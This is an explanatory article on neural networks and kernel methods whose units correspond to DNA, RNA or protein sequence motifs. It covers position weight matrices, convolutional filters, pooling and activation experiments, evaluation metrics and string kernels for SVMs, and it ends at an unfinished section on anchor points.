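# Neural networks whose units are tied to sequence motifs, and what this costs in predictive accuracy

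## What is a sequence motif, and how can a network unit stand for one?

A sequence motif is a short pattern that recurs, with some variation, in DNA, RNA or protein. Many motifs mark places where a protein attaches to the molecule or the cell's machinery cuts it. Biologists have catalogued thousands of them. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained neural networks to predict, from sequence alone, which stretches of DNA a protein will bind or which are open in a given type of cell. These networks often predict well, in large part because of motifs, but their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not show which motifs a given prediction depends on.

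In a smaller family of networks, each unit (a component whose output a person can inspect) stands for one motif, which anyone can read off the trained network. This constraint may reduce predictive accuracy, and researchers disagree about how much.

### Strings and binding sites

A computer can represent DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, one for each chemical base. RNA has U in place of T, and proteins use twenty letters, one for each amino acid. Transcription factors are proteins that bind particular short stretches of DNA and so raise or lower the activity of genes. They can affect genes up to several million bases away, according to *Analysis of Genomic Sequence Motifs for Deciphering Transcription Factor Binding* (Boeva, 2016).

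A transcription factor rarely binds only one exact sequence. The AP-1 family, for instance, binds TGASTCA, where S stands for either C or G. This variation distinguishes a motif from a *k*-mer, which is a string of *k* fixed letters. Some motifs are unrelated to transcription factors. For example, introns, the non-coding stretches that the cell cuts out of an RNA copy of a gene, almost always begin with GU and end with AG.

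Writing a motif as a string with a few permitted alternatives is handy but crude. Boeva points out that a strict version leaves out many sites that work, while a permissive version lets in sites that the protein hardly binds. Biologists therefore mostly use a position weight matrix (PWM), a table with one column for each place in the motif and one row for each possible letter. To make one, they line up a large number of known binding sites and count how often each letter turns up at each place. The usual weight for a letter is

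$$w = \log_2(p/b),$$

where *p* is the letter's probability at that place in the motif and *b* its probability in the background, that is, in DNA generally. The score of a site is the sum of the weights of its letters.

The four-letter motif TGAC might give its preferred letter probability 0.7 at each position and the other three letters 0.1 each, against a background of 0.25 for every letter. A preferred letter then has weight log2(0.7/0.25) = 1.485, and any other letter has weight −1.322. A site's score is the sum of its weights, so the perfect site TGAC scores 5.94 and a site with one mismatch, such as TGTC, scores 3.13. Two mismatches lower the score to 0.33, and four lower it to −5.29. Because the weights are logarithms of probability ratios, adding them multiplies the ratios. The perfect site is about 61 times as likely under the motif's probabilities as under the background's, and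 the site with one mismatch is about nine times as likely.

The user still has to choose what score counts as a match. In random DNA, one position in 256 carries the perfect site, but 13 in 256, or about one in twenty, score 3.13 or better. A lower cutoff finds weaker sites but also produces many chance matches. Boeva mentions cutoffs that yield one match per 1,000 or per 10,000 bases, which no cutoff on a four-letter motif could achieve. Most real motifs are longer, and the one for CTCF, a protein important to the genome's structure, is 19 bases long.

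Published motifs usually appear as sequence logos, with a stack of letters at each place. The stack's height, in bits, shows how much that place matters, up to a maximum of 2 bits where only one letter is allowed. Each place in the TGAC example has 0.64 bits, so the motif is rather vague. JASPAR, a standard open collection of motifs, has 2,633 profiles in its curated core (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025, *JASPAR 2026*).

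PWMs add up the contributions of each position to binding as if they were independent, although neighbouring bases can affect one another. They also leave out everything around the site, including other proteins and the way the cell has packed the DNA. *Optimally choosing PWM motif databases and sequence scanning approaches* describes the score as a rough analogue of binding energy. PWMs are still attractive because they are simple enough that a person can look at the table and know what will score highly.

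### The same sum inside a network

A network takes numbers as input, so one-hot encoding turns each letter into a column of four numbers, with a 1 in the row for that letter and 0 in the others. A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and C becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). This makes every letter equally different from every other, whereas numbering the letters from 1 to 4 would be shorter but would put A closer to C than to T. The network then has to learn any similarities itself. *DeepCLIP*, a network that predicts where proteins bind RNA, is one example. Protein sequences are encoded the same way, with twenty rows.

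Now lay the PWM for TGAC over four neighbouring columns of the encoded sequence, multiply each weight by the number under it, and add up the products. The zeros remove every weight except those of the letters actually present, and what remains is the PWM score. A convolutional filter performs this same operation. It is a small matrix of weights that the network slides along the sequence, one position at a time, computing the sum of products at each stop. Sliding the TGAC matrix along the nine letters ATGACTGTC gives six scores:

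| Start | Window | Score | Score after subtracting 2 and setting negatives to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ATGA | −5.29 | 0 |
| 2 | TGAC | 5.94 | 3.94 |
| 3 | GACT | −5.29 | 0 |
| 4 | ACTG | −5.29 | 0 |
| 5 | CTGT | −5.29 | 0 |
| 6 | TGTC | 3.13 | 1.13 |

The last column adds a bias and an activation function, both standard parts of a neural network. The bias is a constant that the filter adds to every score, here −2, and it acts as the cutoff. The activation function then transforms the result non-linearly. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero. The motif-analysis program *MEPP* does the same with known motifs, subtracting each motif's threshold from its log-odds scores and setting negative results to zero. As one step in a proof, *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) shows that a layer with one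 filter per motif carries out standard PWM scanning exactly when the PWMs are copied into the filters.

Other activation functions suit motifs better in some designs. An exponential turns the scores 5.94 and 3.13 into roughly 380 and 23, so the perfect site scores about sixteen times as high as the other site, instead of less than twice as high.

Pooling usually follows the activation and shrinks the output by keeping only the largest value in each window of positions. Pooling the last column of the table in threes leaves 3.94 and 1.13, and pooling over the whole sequence leaves 3.94. From that number we can still tell that a good site is present and how good it is, but not its exact position.

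The layers between a network's input and output are called hidden layers, and a deep network has several. Basset (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016) has 300 filters in its first layer, two more convolutional layers that respond to arrangements of the first layer's matches, and then two fully connected layers, in which every number feeds into every number of the next. The extra layers help because a motif's effect depends on the sequence around it. When Kelley and colleagues inserted the AP-1 motif into random sequences, it raised most of Basset's predictions but was not enough on its own to make the network predict that the DNA would be open. The surrounding hundred or so bases mattered too. But by the last layer each number mixes hundreds of motif matches, so nobody can trace one motif through the network by eye.

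Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce prediction error, so a trained network's filter weights need not be log-odds like those in a PWM. To see what a filter responds to, researchers align the stretches of sequence that activate it strongly and count the letters at each position, which gives a PWM they can compare with JASPAR. In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) found that many filters hold only part of a motif, because later layers can join the parts. For a unit to reliably stand for a whole motif, the network must therefore be designed to make it do so. One way is to give each unit a single filter and keep it separate from the others until the final sum. Another is to replace the sliding sum with a kernel function, which measures the similarity between a piece of sequence and a stored reference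 pattern.

### Two ways of reading a trained network

Most researchers leave the network as it is and explain it afterwards. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the field evaluates interpretability methods, describes a variety of these post-hoc methods in genomics. For the latest JASPAR release, Ovek Baydar and colleagues trained 1,259 copies of a network called BPNet, each on one binding experiment. They applied DeepLIFT, which assigns every base a score for its contribution to a prediction, and TF-MoDISco, which groups high-scoring stretches into motifs. After clustering and quality checks, they had 353 motif patterns for 240 transcription factors.

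Post-hoc explanation works on any network, including the most accurate one available, but the explanation is a second computation and can differ from the network's own. *Inherently interpretable position-aware convolutional motif kernel networks for biological sequencing data* (Ditz, Reuter and Pfeifer, 2023) takes up the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that in high-stakes settings such as medicine, this risk is reason enough to avoid black-box models. The review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) raises a more technical concern, that a network that predicts well on unseen data can still respond so unevenly to small changes in sequence that scores based on its gradients (how the output shifts as each input shifts) become unstable.

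An inherently interpretable network's own weights and activations show the basis of its predictions, so explaining a prediction takes no second computation. What the network uses may differ from what the protein or the cell uses.

Either sort of reading can be global or local. A global reading describes what the model has learned overall, and a local reading explains one prediction. Suppose the TGAC unit above feeds the final sum with a weight of 0.5. This weight is part of the global reading because it is the same for every sequence. For the sequence ATGACTGTC, the pooled output is 3.94, so the unit contributes 1.97 to that prediction. For a sequence with no site, it contributes nothing. *ExplaiNN* (Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues, 2023) uses this product of output and weight as its local importance score.

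Explanations of individual predictions let a specialist catch mistakes. Ditz and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a strain of HIV resists the drug nelfinavir. For individual strains, the network marked the amino acid asparagine at position 88 as a sign of resistance, but the ordinary, susceptible virus has asparagine there. A virologist would know to discount that mark, even where the overall prediction was correct.

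### What the networks predict, and how to score them

Five prediction tasks recur in this literature. For protein binding, the network predicts whether a given transcription factor attaches to a stretch of DNA, and it is trained on results from an assay called ChIP-seq. For chromatin accessibility, it predicts how open a stretch of DNA is to binding proteins, which ATAC-seq and DNase-seq measure across the genome. Basset did this for 600-base stretches in 164 cell types. Enhancers are stretches of DNA, often far from any gene, that raise gene activity, and the network predicts how strong that effect is. For splice sites, it distinguishes the real cutting points in RNA from decoys, which is hard because GU and AG, the letter pairs that usually mark these points, occur all over the genome by chance. For drug resistance, it uses the amino-acid sequence of a viral protein, such as HIV's 99-letter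 protease, to predict whether the virus will withstand a given drug.

For enhancer activity researchers report the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predicted values follow measured ones in a straight line. The remaining tasks are generally yes-or-no questions. The network gives a score, a cutoff turns the score into an answer, and comparing answers with the truth gives four counts: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It flatters a model whenever one class is rare, and for this reason Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend a measure that draws on all four counts:

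$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 when every answer is right, −1 when every answer is wrong, and 0 on average for coin tossing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 viral samples are resistant, and a model flags 100 samples as resistant, 60 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 92% and its MCC is 0.56. Calling every sample susceptible would give an accuracy of 90% but an MCC of 0.

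Two further measures avoid choosing a cutoff. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive above a random negative. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all cutoffs. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positives that the model flags. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the proportion of positives, so the same AUPRC can be poor on one dataset and impressive on another. Basset averaged an AUROC of 0.895 and an AUPRC of 0.561. In the median cell type only 8.2% of the sites were open, so guessing would have given an AUPRC of about 0.08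 there.

Saito and Rehmsmeier, like many biologists, prefer the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute this rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbours in the ranking improves AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair sits, but improves AUPRC more the higher the pair is. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on how the predictions will be used, not on how rare positives are. A laboratory that can test only its fifty best candidates has reason to care most about the top of the ranking, while a clinic that must not miss a resistant virus has reason to care about the bottom.

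The choice between AUROC and AUPRC can reverse a comparison. On one benchmark of acceptor splice sites, where introns end, the network of Ditz and colleagues had a slightly lower AUROC than an older kernel method (0.97 against 0.98) but a much higher AUPRC (0.65 against 0.32).

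## Do the filters of an ordinary network already match motifs?

In the three studies below, the share of filters that matched any known motif ranged from about a tenth to a half. Papers that introduce a neural network for DNA often show a few first-layer filters beside motifs from a database. The resemblance can be striking, but these figures tend to show the best examples. If ordinary training reliably gave every filter a whole motif, there would be little reason to constrain a network.

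### From a filter to a database entry

Researchers turn a filter into a table of letter frequencies by counting the letters in the stretches of sequence that activate it strongly, but they use different thresholds for strong activation. Kelley and colleagues kept every stretch that drove a Basset filter above half of its maximum output. Koo and Eddy took the stretch that activated the filter most in each sequence and dropped the sequence if that stretch fell below 70% of the highest possible output. *Enhancing the interpretability of transcription factor binding site prediction using attention mechanism* (2020), which introduced the TBiNet network, also takes the top stretch in each sequence but requires only an output above zero.

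The choice of cutoff can change the motif. The TGAC filter above gives 3.94 for a perfect site and 1.13, or 29% of the maximum, for a site with one mismatch. A cutoff at half the maximum keeps only perfect sites, so the logo shows four letters at the full 2 bits each and hides the filter's response to one-mismatch sites. A cutoff at a quarter of the maximum also includes the twelve possible one-mismatch sites. In random DNA, the preferred letter then makes up 10 of every 13 counts in each column, or 77%, which is close to the 70% used to build the filter.

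Most researchers then use a program called Tomtom to compare the table with a database of known motifs. It slides the table along each motif, adds up the similarity of the overlapping columns, and estimates the P-value for that comparison, which is the probability that a random motif would fit at least as well. A database holds hundreds or thousands of motifs, so each filter has that many chances to match one by accident. Tomtom's E-value allows for this by multiplying the P-value by the number of motifs in the database, while a cutoff on its q-value limits the expected share of false matches among those reported. A cutoff of 0.05 is much looser on the P-value than on the E-value or q-value.

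### How often filters match

At a q-value cutoff of 0.1, 45% of Basset's 300 filters matched a protein's motif in CIS-BP, another large database. Twelve filters matched CTCF, covering overlapping portions and variants of its 19-base site, and four matched AP-1. Many of the unmatched filters held fragments of known motifs that were too partial to be significant matches in Tomtom. Others detected the general composition of the DNA, such as runs of A and T, or the letter pair CG, which cells can modify chemically. A few held clear patterns that matched nothing and might belong to uncatalogued proteins.

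Wesolowska-Andersen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning models predict regulatory variants in pancreatic islets*, found far fewer matches. They trained 1,000 networks on 30 datasets from pancreatic islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin. They used many networks because each run starts from different random weights and produces a different network. The networks predicted well, with a mean AUROC of 0.95 for features of promoters (the stretches where the copying of a gene begins) and 0.89 for open chromatin. On average, though, only 29 of 320 filters matched a known motif at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

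Another 148 filters matched no known motif, but their output still varied from place to place, so the later layers could use them. Wesolowska-Andersen and colleagues suggest that these filters may represent new motifs. Some may, but many of Basset's filters were fragments of motifs, so these are at least as likely to be partial motifs.

The thousand networks together gave a much better inventory of motifs than any one of them. Filters matched the FOXA1 motif in 838 networks, the CTCF motif in 833 and the HNF1A motif in 418. A researcher who trained only one network would more likely than not have missed HNF1A, which matters to the development and function of the pancreas.

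TransBind, a network that combines DNA sequence with information about the binding protein, has the highest share of matching filters of the three. Basnet and Cheng (2026), in *Integrating protein and DNA embeddings for improving genome-wide transcription factor binding site*, ran Tomtom on the filters' own weights and found that 160 of 320 matched a JASPAR motif at P < 0.05. They report an AUROC of 0.951 for the network, averaged over 690 binding experiments.

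The 160 filters matched at most 125 different motifs, because 36 of them matched CTCF, but their abstract describes them as 160 known motifs. Basnet and Cheng mention no correction for the number of comparisons, so some of the matches may be due to chance. Twenty-seven filters matched at P < 10⁻⁶, and those matches would remain significant if their P-values were multiplied by the number of profiles in JASPAR's core collection.

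The three shares (45%, 9% and 50%) were calculated using different databases, cutoffs and ways of reading the filters, so they can't be used to rank the networks. The loose cutoff remains common. *DeepGeSeq*, a 2026 software library, also turns first-layer filters into PWMs and accepts Tomtom matches at P < 0.05.

### Why a motif ends up in pieces

A network with several layers does not need whole motifs in its first one. Koo and Eddy illustrate this with two first-layer filters, one matching GTG and the other CAC, and a sequence that contains three patterns: CACGTG, GTGCAC, and CAC and GTG with any three letters between them. If pooling keeps the largest value in every three positions, the output still shows roughly where each fragment occurred. A filter in the second layer can then distinguish CAC followed directly by GTG from the reverse order and from the version with a gap, so the network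 can recognise all three patterns from two fragments.

If pooling instead keeps one value per twenty positions, the second layer's input indicates only that both fragments occurred somewhere in the window. This input is the same for all three patterns, so the network can distinguish them only if its first-layer filters represent the whole patterns.

Training doesn't complete a motif fragment in a first-layer filter once the later layers can assemble the whole motif from fragments. It adjusts weights in proportion to how much the adjustment would reduce the prediction error, and by then the error is small, so the filters stop changing. Koo and Eddy call a motif spread across filters a distributed representation and one whole motif per filter a localist representation.

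### What pooling changes

To test this, Koo and Eddy made 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and planted one to five binding sites in each, drawn from the motifs of 12 transcription factors. The network had to predict which of the 12 were present. It had 30 first-layer filters, each 19 letters long, then a second convolutional layer and a fully connected one. They varied the first pooling window from 1 (no pooling) to 100 and adjusted the second so that their product was always 100. They then repeated the test on real 1,000-letter sequences from ChIP-seq experiments on the same 12 factors, counting a filter's match as relevant if the motif belonged to one of those factors.

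| First pooling window | Planted sites: AUROC | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif | Real DNA: AUPRC | Filters matching a relevant motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 24% | 1% | 0.626 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 1% | 0.609 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% | 0.601 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 99% | 97% | 0.583 | 75% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% | 0.580 | 75% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 93% | 92% | 0.582 | 73% |
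| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% | 0.554 | 74% |

On the planted sites, the network without pooling and the one with a pooling window of 25 differ by 0.001 in AUROC. Over five training runs, 1 of the 150 filters in the network without pooling matched a planted motif, compared with 147 in the network with pooling, a difference in readability that was not visible in the accuracy.

The no-pooling network still learned the motifs, but in its second layer, where 85% of the filters matched a planted motif. When Koo and Eddy added a third convolutional layer and postponed all pooling until after it, the whole motifs appeared in the third layer instead, with match rates of 0%, 1% and 89% in the three layers.

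The table also shows that filters can match database motifs that aren't in the data. With a pooling window of 4, 45% of the filters matched something in JASPAR, but only 13% matched a motif that Koo and Eddy had planted. With real DNA, nobody has a complete list of the motifs present, so a share like TransBind's 50% may include false matches of this kind. However, TransBind pools in windows of 13, which is in the range where Koo and Eddy's filters did hold whole motifs.

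Lengthening the filters does not solve the problem. Every network in the table had 19-letter filters, long enough to hold a whole motif, but with little pooling they did not learn whole motifs. Filters of 9 letters matched planted motifs 98% of the time with a pooling window of 25 and 3% with a window of 4. The 98% includes partial matches, because a 9-letter filter held only part of the longer motifs, such as those of SRF and STAT1, and Tomtom still counted the part as a match.

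Koo and Eddy tested an extreme case, with filters only 3 letters long. With light pooling, the network assembled the motifs in later layers and reached an AUROC of 0.968, though no filter matched a planted motif. With a pooling window of 50, it could not assemble them, and its AUROC fell to about 0.65.

Two further variations support the idea that first-layer filters match motifs when later layers cannot assemble them from fragments, and that pooling is just one way to prevent this assembly. In one, Koo and Eddy kept the pooling window at 2 but shortened the second-layer filters from 5 positions to 1, so that no second-layer filter could combine neighbouring positions. The share of first-layer filters matching a planted motif rose from 1% to 75%, and AUROC stayed at 0.969. In the other, they used a pooling window of 50 but moved it only two positions at a time, which keeps the output long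 but blurs each fragment's location. The share of matching filters was 89%, with a lower AUROC of 0.921.

On real DNA, the networks with readable filters were less accurate. AUPRC fell from 0.626 without pooling to 0.580 with a window of 25. Koo and Eddy explain that fragments can combine into many different patterns, whereas a layer of whole motifs can detect only as many patterns as it has filters, and real sequences contain more than 12 patterns that matter. Adding filters to the network with the window of 25 supports this explanation. With 120 filters instead of 30, its AUPRC rose to 0.637, slightly above the 30-filter network without pooling. They did not train the network without pooling with 120 filters, so part of the gap might return if both networks had the same number. The match rates printed for the larger networks on real DNA are identical to the planted-site figures, which looks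 like a copying error, so it is unclear how readable their filters were.

### A steeper activation function

Wide pooling discards the position of each match, which a deeper network could use. Koo and Ploenzke (2021), in *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations*, kept this information by changing only the activation after the first layer, from a ReLU to an exponential.

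An exponential activation widens the gap between a strong match and a weaker one, and the ratio of their outputs depends only on the difference between their scores. A score of 4 gives 7.4 times the output of a score of 2, as does a score of 10 compared with 8. Under ReLU, those ratios are 2 and 1.25.

Koo and Ploenzke argue that an exponential activation pushes filters to respond less to background DNA. When a ReLU filter responds weakly to background, the later layers can learn to cancel the noise. An exponential magnifies the noise too much for later layers to cancel, because they respond roughly in proportion to their input. Training therefore has to lower the background scores in the filter itself, and a person can read a filter that scores high on a motif and low on everything else.

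They tested two networks that would normally build motifs from pieces, one with a pooling window of 2 and one with four convolutional layers, on the same kind of planted-site data. With an exponential activation function, 94% of the first network's filters and 95% of the second's matched planted motifs, while hardly any did with ReLU. Accuracy was about the same with either function.

The filters also worked as motif scanners. When Koo and Ploenzke slid the deeper network's exponential filters along test sequences, the scores separated planted sites from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.89. The average was 0.88 for a log-odds PWM made from the true motif and 0.39, worse than guessing, for the same network's ReLU filters. The AUROC varied a lot between sequences, but it is still impressive that filters learned from the labels alone did about as well as the true motif.

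The results on real DNA are less dramatic. On the 12-factor ChIP-seq data, 1% of the deeper network's filters matched a relevant motif with ReLU and 58% did with the exponential, while the share matching any motif in JASPAR rose from 26% to 86%. In a copy of Basset, JASPAR matches went from 37% to 62% and AUPRC from 0.486 to 0.489. In two smaller tests of protein binding, AUROC went from 0.882 with ReLU to 0.898 with the exponential for ZBED2, and from 0.985 to 0.982 for IRF1. Koo and Ploenzke trained the Basset copies and the ZBED2 and IRF1 networks only once each, so these results are best read as showing no detectable effect of the exponential on accuracy.

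Steepness alone does not explain the effect, since a ReLU with a slope of 400 left the filters as unreadable as before. When Koo and Ploenzke shifted and rescaled ReLU and two other common functions to resemble an exponential for inputs between −4 and 4, the filters matched motifs about as often as with the real exponential. Reshaping the exponential to resemble a ReLU mostly destroyed the benefit. They suspect that the benefit comes from a sharp bend placed away from zero, which separates signal from background, but they do not settle the question. The exponential has since been used in inherently interpretable networks such as ExplaiNN, where Novakovsky and colleagues include one in each unit because it improves the recovery of motifs.

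### Networks with attention layers

Many newer networks add recurrent or attention layers on top of the convolution. A recurrent layer reads the sequence in order and carries information along, while an attention layer lets every position draw on every other. In principle, an attention layer can show which motifs act together, but this helps only if each filter represents a motif, since an interaction between two unidentified filters means little to a biologist. *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* (2026) makes a similar point, that the interactions read from such networks are only as accurate as Tomtom's matching of filters to motifs.

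Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, tested whether adding recurrent and attention layers changes what the filters learn. They added various combinations of these layers to three base designs, one with a pooling window of 24 and two with small windows. On the planted-site task, nearly all the networks reached a similar AUPRC. The exceptions had four stacked transformer layers, each of which combines attention with a small fully connected network.

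The number of filters that matched planted motifs depended mostly on the base design and the activation function. Filters learned motifs with either ReLU or exponential activation when pooling was wide, but they needed the exponential when pooling windows were small. In the networks with small windows and ReLU, the recurrent and attention layers apparently helped to assemble motifs from pieces. Ghotra and colleagues would rather have the filters do this so that attention can deal with interactions.

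They trained each network ten times and reported the best three runs because the deepest networks sometimes failed to train. All the data was synthetic, and the spacing between planted motifs had no effect on the labels, so the experiment shows little about whether attention would find real interactions.

### Choosing a network by its accuracy

In their 2026 review, Nagai and colleagues conclude that unconstrained first-layer filters do not reliably learn motifs, and that stable motifs appear only under strong architectural constraints such as wide pooling or a highly non-linear activation. They also observe that broad searches over designs and training settings routinely produce several models of similar accuracy. Choosing the model with the best score therefore does not ensure that its filters are readable.

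Researchers mostly extract motifs from an ordinary network with attribution methods such as DeepLIFT, as Ovek Baydar and colleagues did for JASPAR, rather than by reading its filters. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* instead adds a training penalty that pushes each filter towards a single motif.

Koo and Eddy point out that even when a filter has learned a whole motif, a picture of the filter does not show how much weight later layers give it or, in a network with many outputs, which outputs it affects. The number of filters that match a motif is not a reliable measure of its importance either. All 12 motifs were equally common in Koo and Eddy's synthetic data, yet some took up more filters than others, probably because they were easier to find from a random start. Basset's twelve CTCF filters are therefore weak evidence that CTCF matters most to open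 chromatin. Kelley and colleagues tested this separately by inserting known motifs into many sequences and measuring how the predictions changed, and they found that CTCF was the most predictive.

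## How can a kernel function become a network layer?

An ordinary network's filters often hold only part of a motif, because later layers can supply the rest. In a kernel layer, each unit holds a reference pattern, and its output depends on how closely a piece of the sequence resembles that pattern. Biologists were already classifying sequences with kernel functions in the 2000s, before these networks existed, and could read some of the results as lists of important words and positions.

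### Similarity as an inner product

A kernel function takes two inputs and returns a score for how similar they are. Not every similarity score qualifies. There must be some way to turn each input into a list of numbers so that the score equals the inner product of the two lists, meaning the sum of their products entry by entry:

$$K(x,y)=\langle\Phi(x),\Phi(y)\rangle$$

Here Φ is the feature map, and the space of all such lists is the feature space. A list may have millions of entries, or infinitely many, which is fine as long as there is a quicker way to compute *K*. Researchers call this shortcut the kernel trick.

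The simplest kernel for sequences compares word counts. *The Spectrum Kernel* (Leslie, Eskin and Noble, 2002) represents a sequence by a list of how often each possible word of *k* letters occurs in it. With three-letter words, the list has 64 entries for DNA and 8,000 for proteins. The kernel *K*(*x*,*y*) is the dot product of the lists for sequences *x* and *y*. GATTA contains GAT, ATT and TTA, while GATAA contains GAT, ATA and TAA. They share only GAT, which occurs once in each, so their kernel is 1. Long sequences tend to share more words just because they are long, so the kernel is usually divided by √(*K*(*x*,*x*)*K*(*y*,*y*)), which gives every sequence a similarity of 1 with itself. GATTA and GATAA each have a kernel of 3 with themselves, so their normalised kernel is 1/3.

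The spectrum kernel treats ATT and ATA as unrelated words. *Mismatch string kernels for SVM protein classification* (Leslie, Eskin and colleagues, 2003) relaxed this by counting each word towards every word that differs from it in at most *m* letters. With *m* = 1, a three-letter word counts towards itself and nine neighbours. The two copies of GAT now share ten entries instead of one, and ATT and ATA share four (AT followed by any letter). Summing the shared entries over all pairs of words gives 26 for GATTA and GATAA, or 0.68 after normalisation.

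### Adding position

Word counts discard position, which is important for signals such as splice sites. The weighted degree kernel counts a word only if both sequences have it at the same position. Sonnenburg, Schweikert and colleagues (2007), in *Accurate splice site prediction using support vector machines*, count matching words of every length δ from 1 to *d* and give each match the weight *d* − δ + 1. Longer matches get smaller weights because the many shorter matches inside them are counted too.

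This kernel is fragile because inserting one letter near the start of a sequence misaligns everything after it. The version with shifts therefore also counts a word that has moved by *s* places, with a weight that falls as 1/(2(*s*+1)). Sonnenburg and colleagues allow larger shifts further from the splice site.

The oligo kernel of Meinicke, Tech and colleagues (2004), in *Oligo kernels for datamining on biological sequences*, replaces the allowed range of shifts with a smooth curve. For every word ω, it places a bell-shaped bump of width σ at each position where ω occurs. Two sequences are similar if their bumps for the same words overlap. Up to a constant, the overlap has a simple formula:

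$$K(x,y)=\sum_{\omega}\;\sum_{p\in S_\omega(x)}\;\sum_{q\in S_\omega(y)}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(p-q)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *S*<sub>ω</sub>(*x*) is the set of positions at which ω occurs in *x*. As σ shrinks to zero, only words at identical positions count. As σ grows without limit, position stops mattering and the normalised kernel becomes the spectrum kernel. In between, σ sets the tolerance. Mersch, Gepperth and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic detection of exonic splicing enhancers (ESEs) using SVMs*, give the example of σ = 2.5, where a word three places out of line still contributes 70% of a perfect match.

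The table compares GATTA with GATAA, which has one letter changed, and with AGATT, which is GATTA moved one place to the right with its last letter cut off. All values are normalised.

| Kernel | GATTA and GATAA | GATTA and AGATT |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum, three-letter words | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mismatch, three-letter words, one mismatch | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Weighted degree, words of up to three letters | 0.65 | 0.12 |
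| Weighted degree with shifts of one place | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Oligo, three-letter words, σ = 1 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Choosing a kernel thus means deciding in advance which changes to a sequence should matter.

### Reading a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that learns a weight α for each training sequence and scores a new sequence *x* by its similarity to all of them:

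$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i,x)+b$$

Here *y* is +1 or −1 depending on the class of the training sequence, and *b* is a constant. Most α values usually end up at zero. In this form the model is hard to interpret, because its predictions depend on comparisons with training sequences. But *K* is an inner product, so the terms of the sum can be combined into a single list of weights, *w* = Σα<sub>i</sub>*y*<sub>i</sub>Φ(*x*<sub>i</sub>), with one weight for each entry of the feature space. For the spectrum kernel that is one weight per word. Leslie and colleagues put these weights in a look-up table and classified a protein by moving along its sequence and adding up the weights of its words.

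The oligo kernel gives each word a curve of weights along the sequence. Meinicke and colleagues trained a close relative of the SVM to find where genes start in the bacterium *E. coli*. They had 722 verified starts and 854 decoys, each in a window of 200 letters. The best oligo kernel for a single word length used three-letter words and misclassified 8.9% of the test sequences. The best spectrum kernel misclassified 44.6%, little better than guessing, so position was essential.

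The weights made biological sense. ATG, the usual start signal, had a sharp positive peak at the start position. GTG and TTG, which also start genes but less often, had strong negative weights there. GGA and similar words peaked about ten letters earlier, at the Shine-Dalgarno sequence, where a bacterium's protein-making machinery attaches. That peak was wider than the one for ATG, which is consistent with the known variation in the distance between the two signals.

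Sonnenburg and colleagues did something similar for splice sites in five organisms. For each position and word length, they plotted the largest weight of any word. The plots showed a signal 20 to 30 letters before the end of the intron. This is very likely the branch point, a site inside the intron that takes part in splicing.

These readings had two weaknesses. There were many weights, nearly a million for six-letter words in a window of 200 letters, and the weights were correlated, because a single binding site raises the weight of every short word inside it. *ML2Motif* describes positional oligomer importance matrices, which score words in a way that accounts for these correlations. *SVM2Motif* still describes SVMs with a weighted degree kernel as black boxes, although they were among the most accurate methods for DNA and one had won a comparison of 19 models for finding where transcription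 starts.

The other weakness was that variants of one motif appear as separate words, and a person has to notice that they belong together. When Mersch and colleagues looked for exonic splicing enhancers, short signals that promote the use of a nearby splice site, their top-ranked words included pieces of both GAGGAG and GAAGAA. Their best classifier combined words of three to eight letters and reached an accuracy of 90.7%, but to make interpretation easier they trained separate kernels, each with a single word length, and accepted a lower accuracy.

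### The matrix of all pairs

The standard way to train a kernel method uses a table, called the Gram matrix, of the similarity between every pair of training sequences. With *n* sequences the table has *n*² entries, so a million sequences need a trillion. The method of Meinicke and colleagues also requires solving a system of *n* equations, which takes time proportional to *n*³, and in practice they could train on only a few thousand examples.

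Some string kernels can handle large datasets. Sonnenburg and colleagues trained SVMs on up to nine million human sequences by working directly with the word weights, which are mostly zero. For sites where human introns end, their AUPRC was 0.54, against 0.16 for Markov chains, simpler models that predict each letter from those before it. This method needs a list of discrete words, so it does not work for every kernel.

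In *End-to-End Kernel Learning with Supervised Convolutional Kernel Networks*, Mairal (2016) considers it a more serious limitation that a kernel fixes the representation of the data before training, whereas a neural network adapts its representation to the task. An SVM can learn that GAT matters, but it can't improve the similarity measure it started with.

### Anchor points

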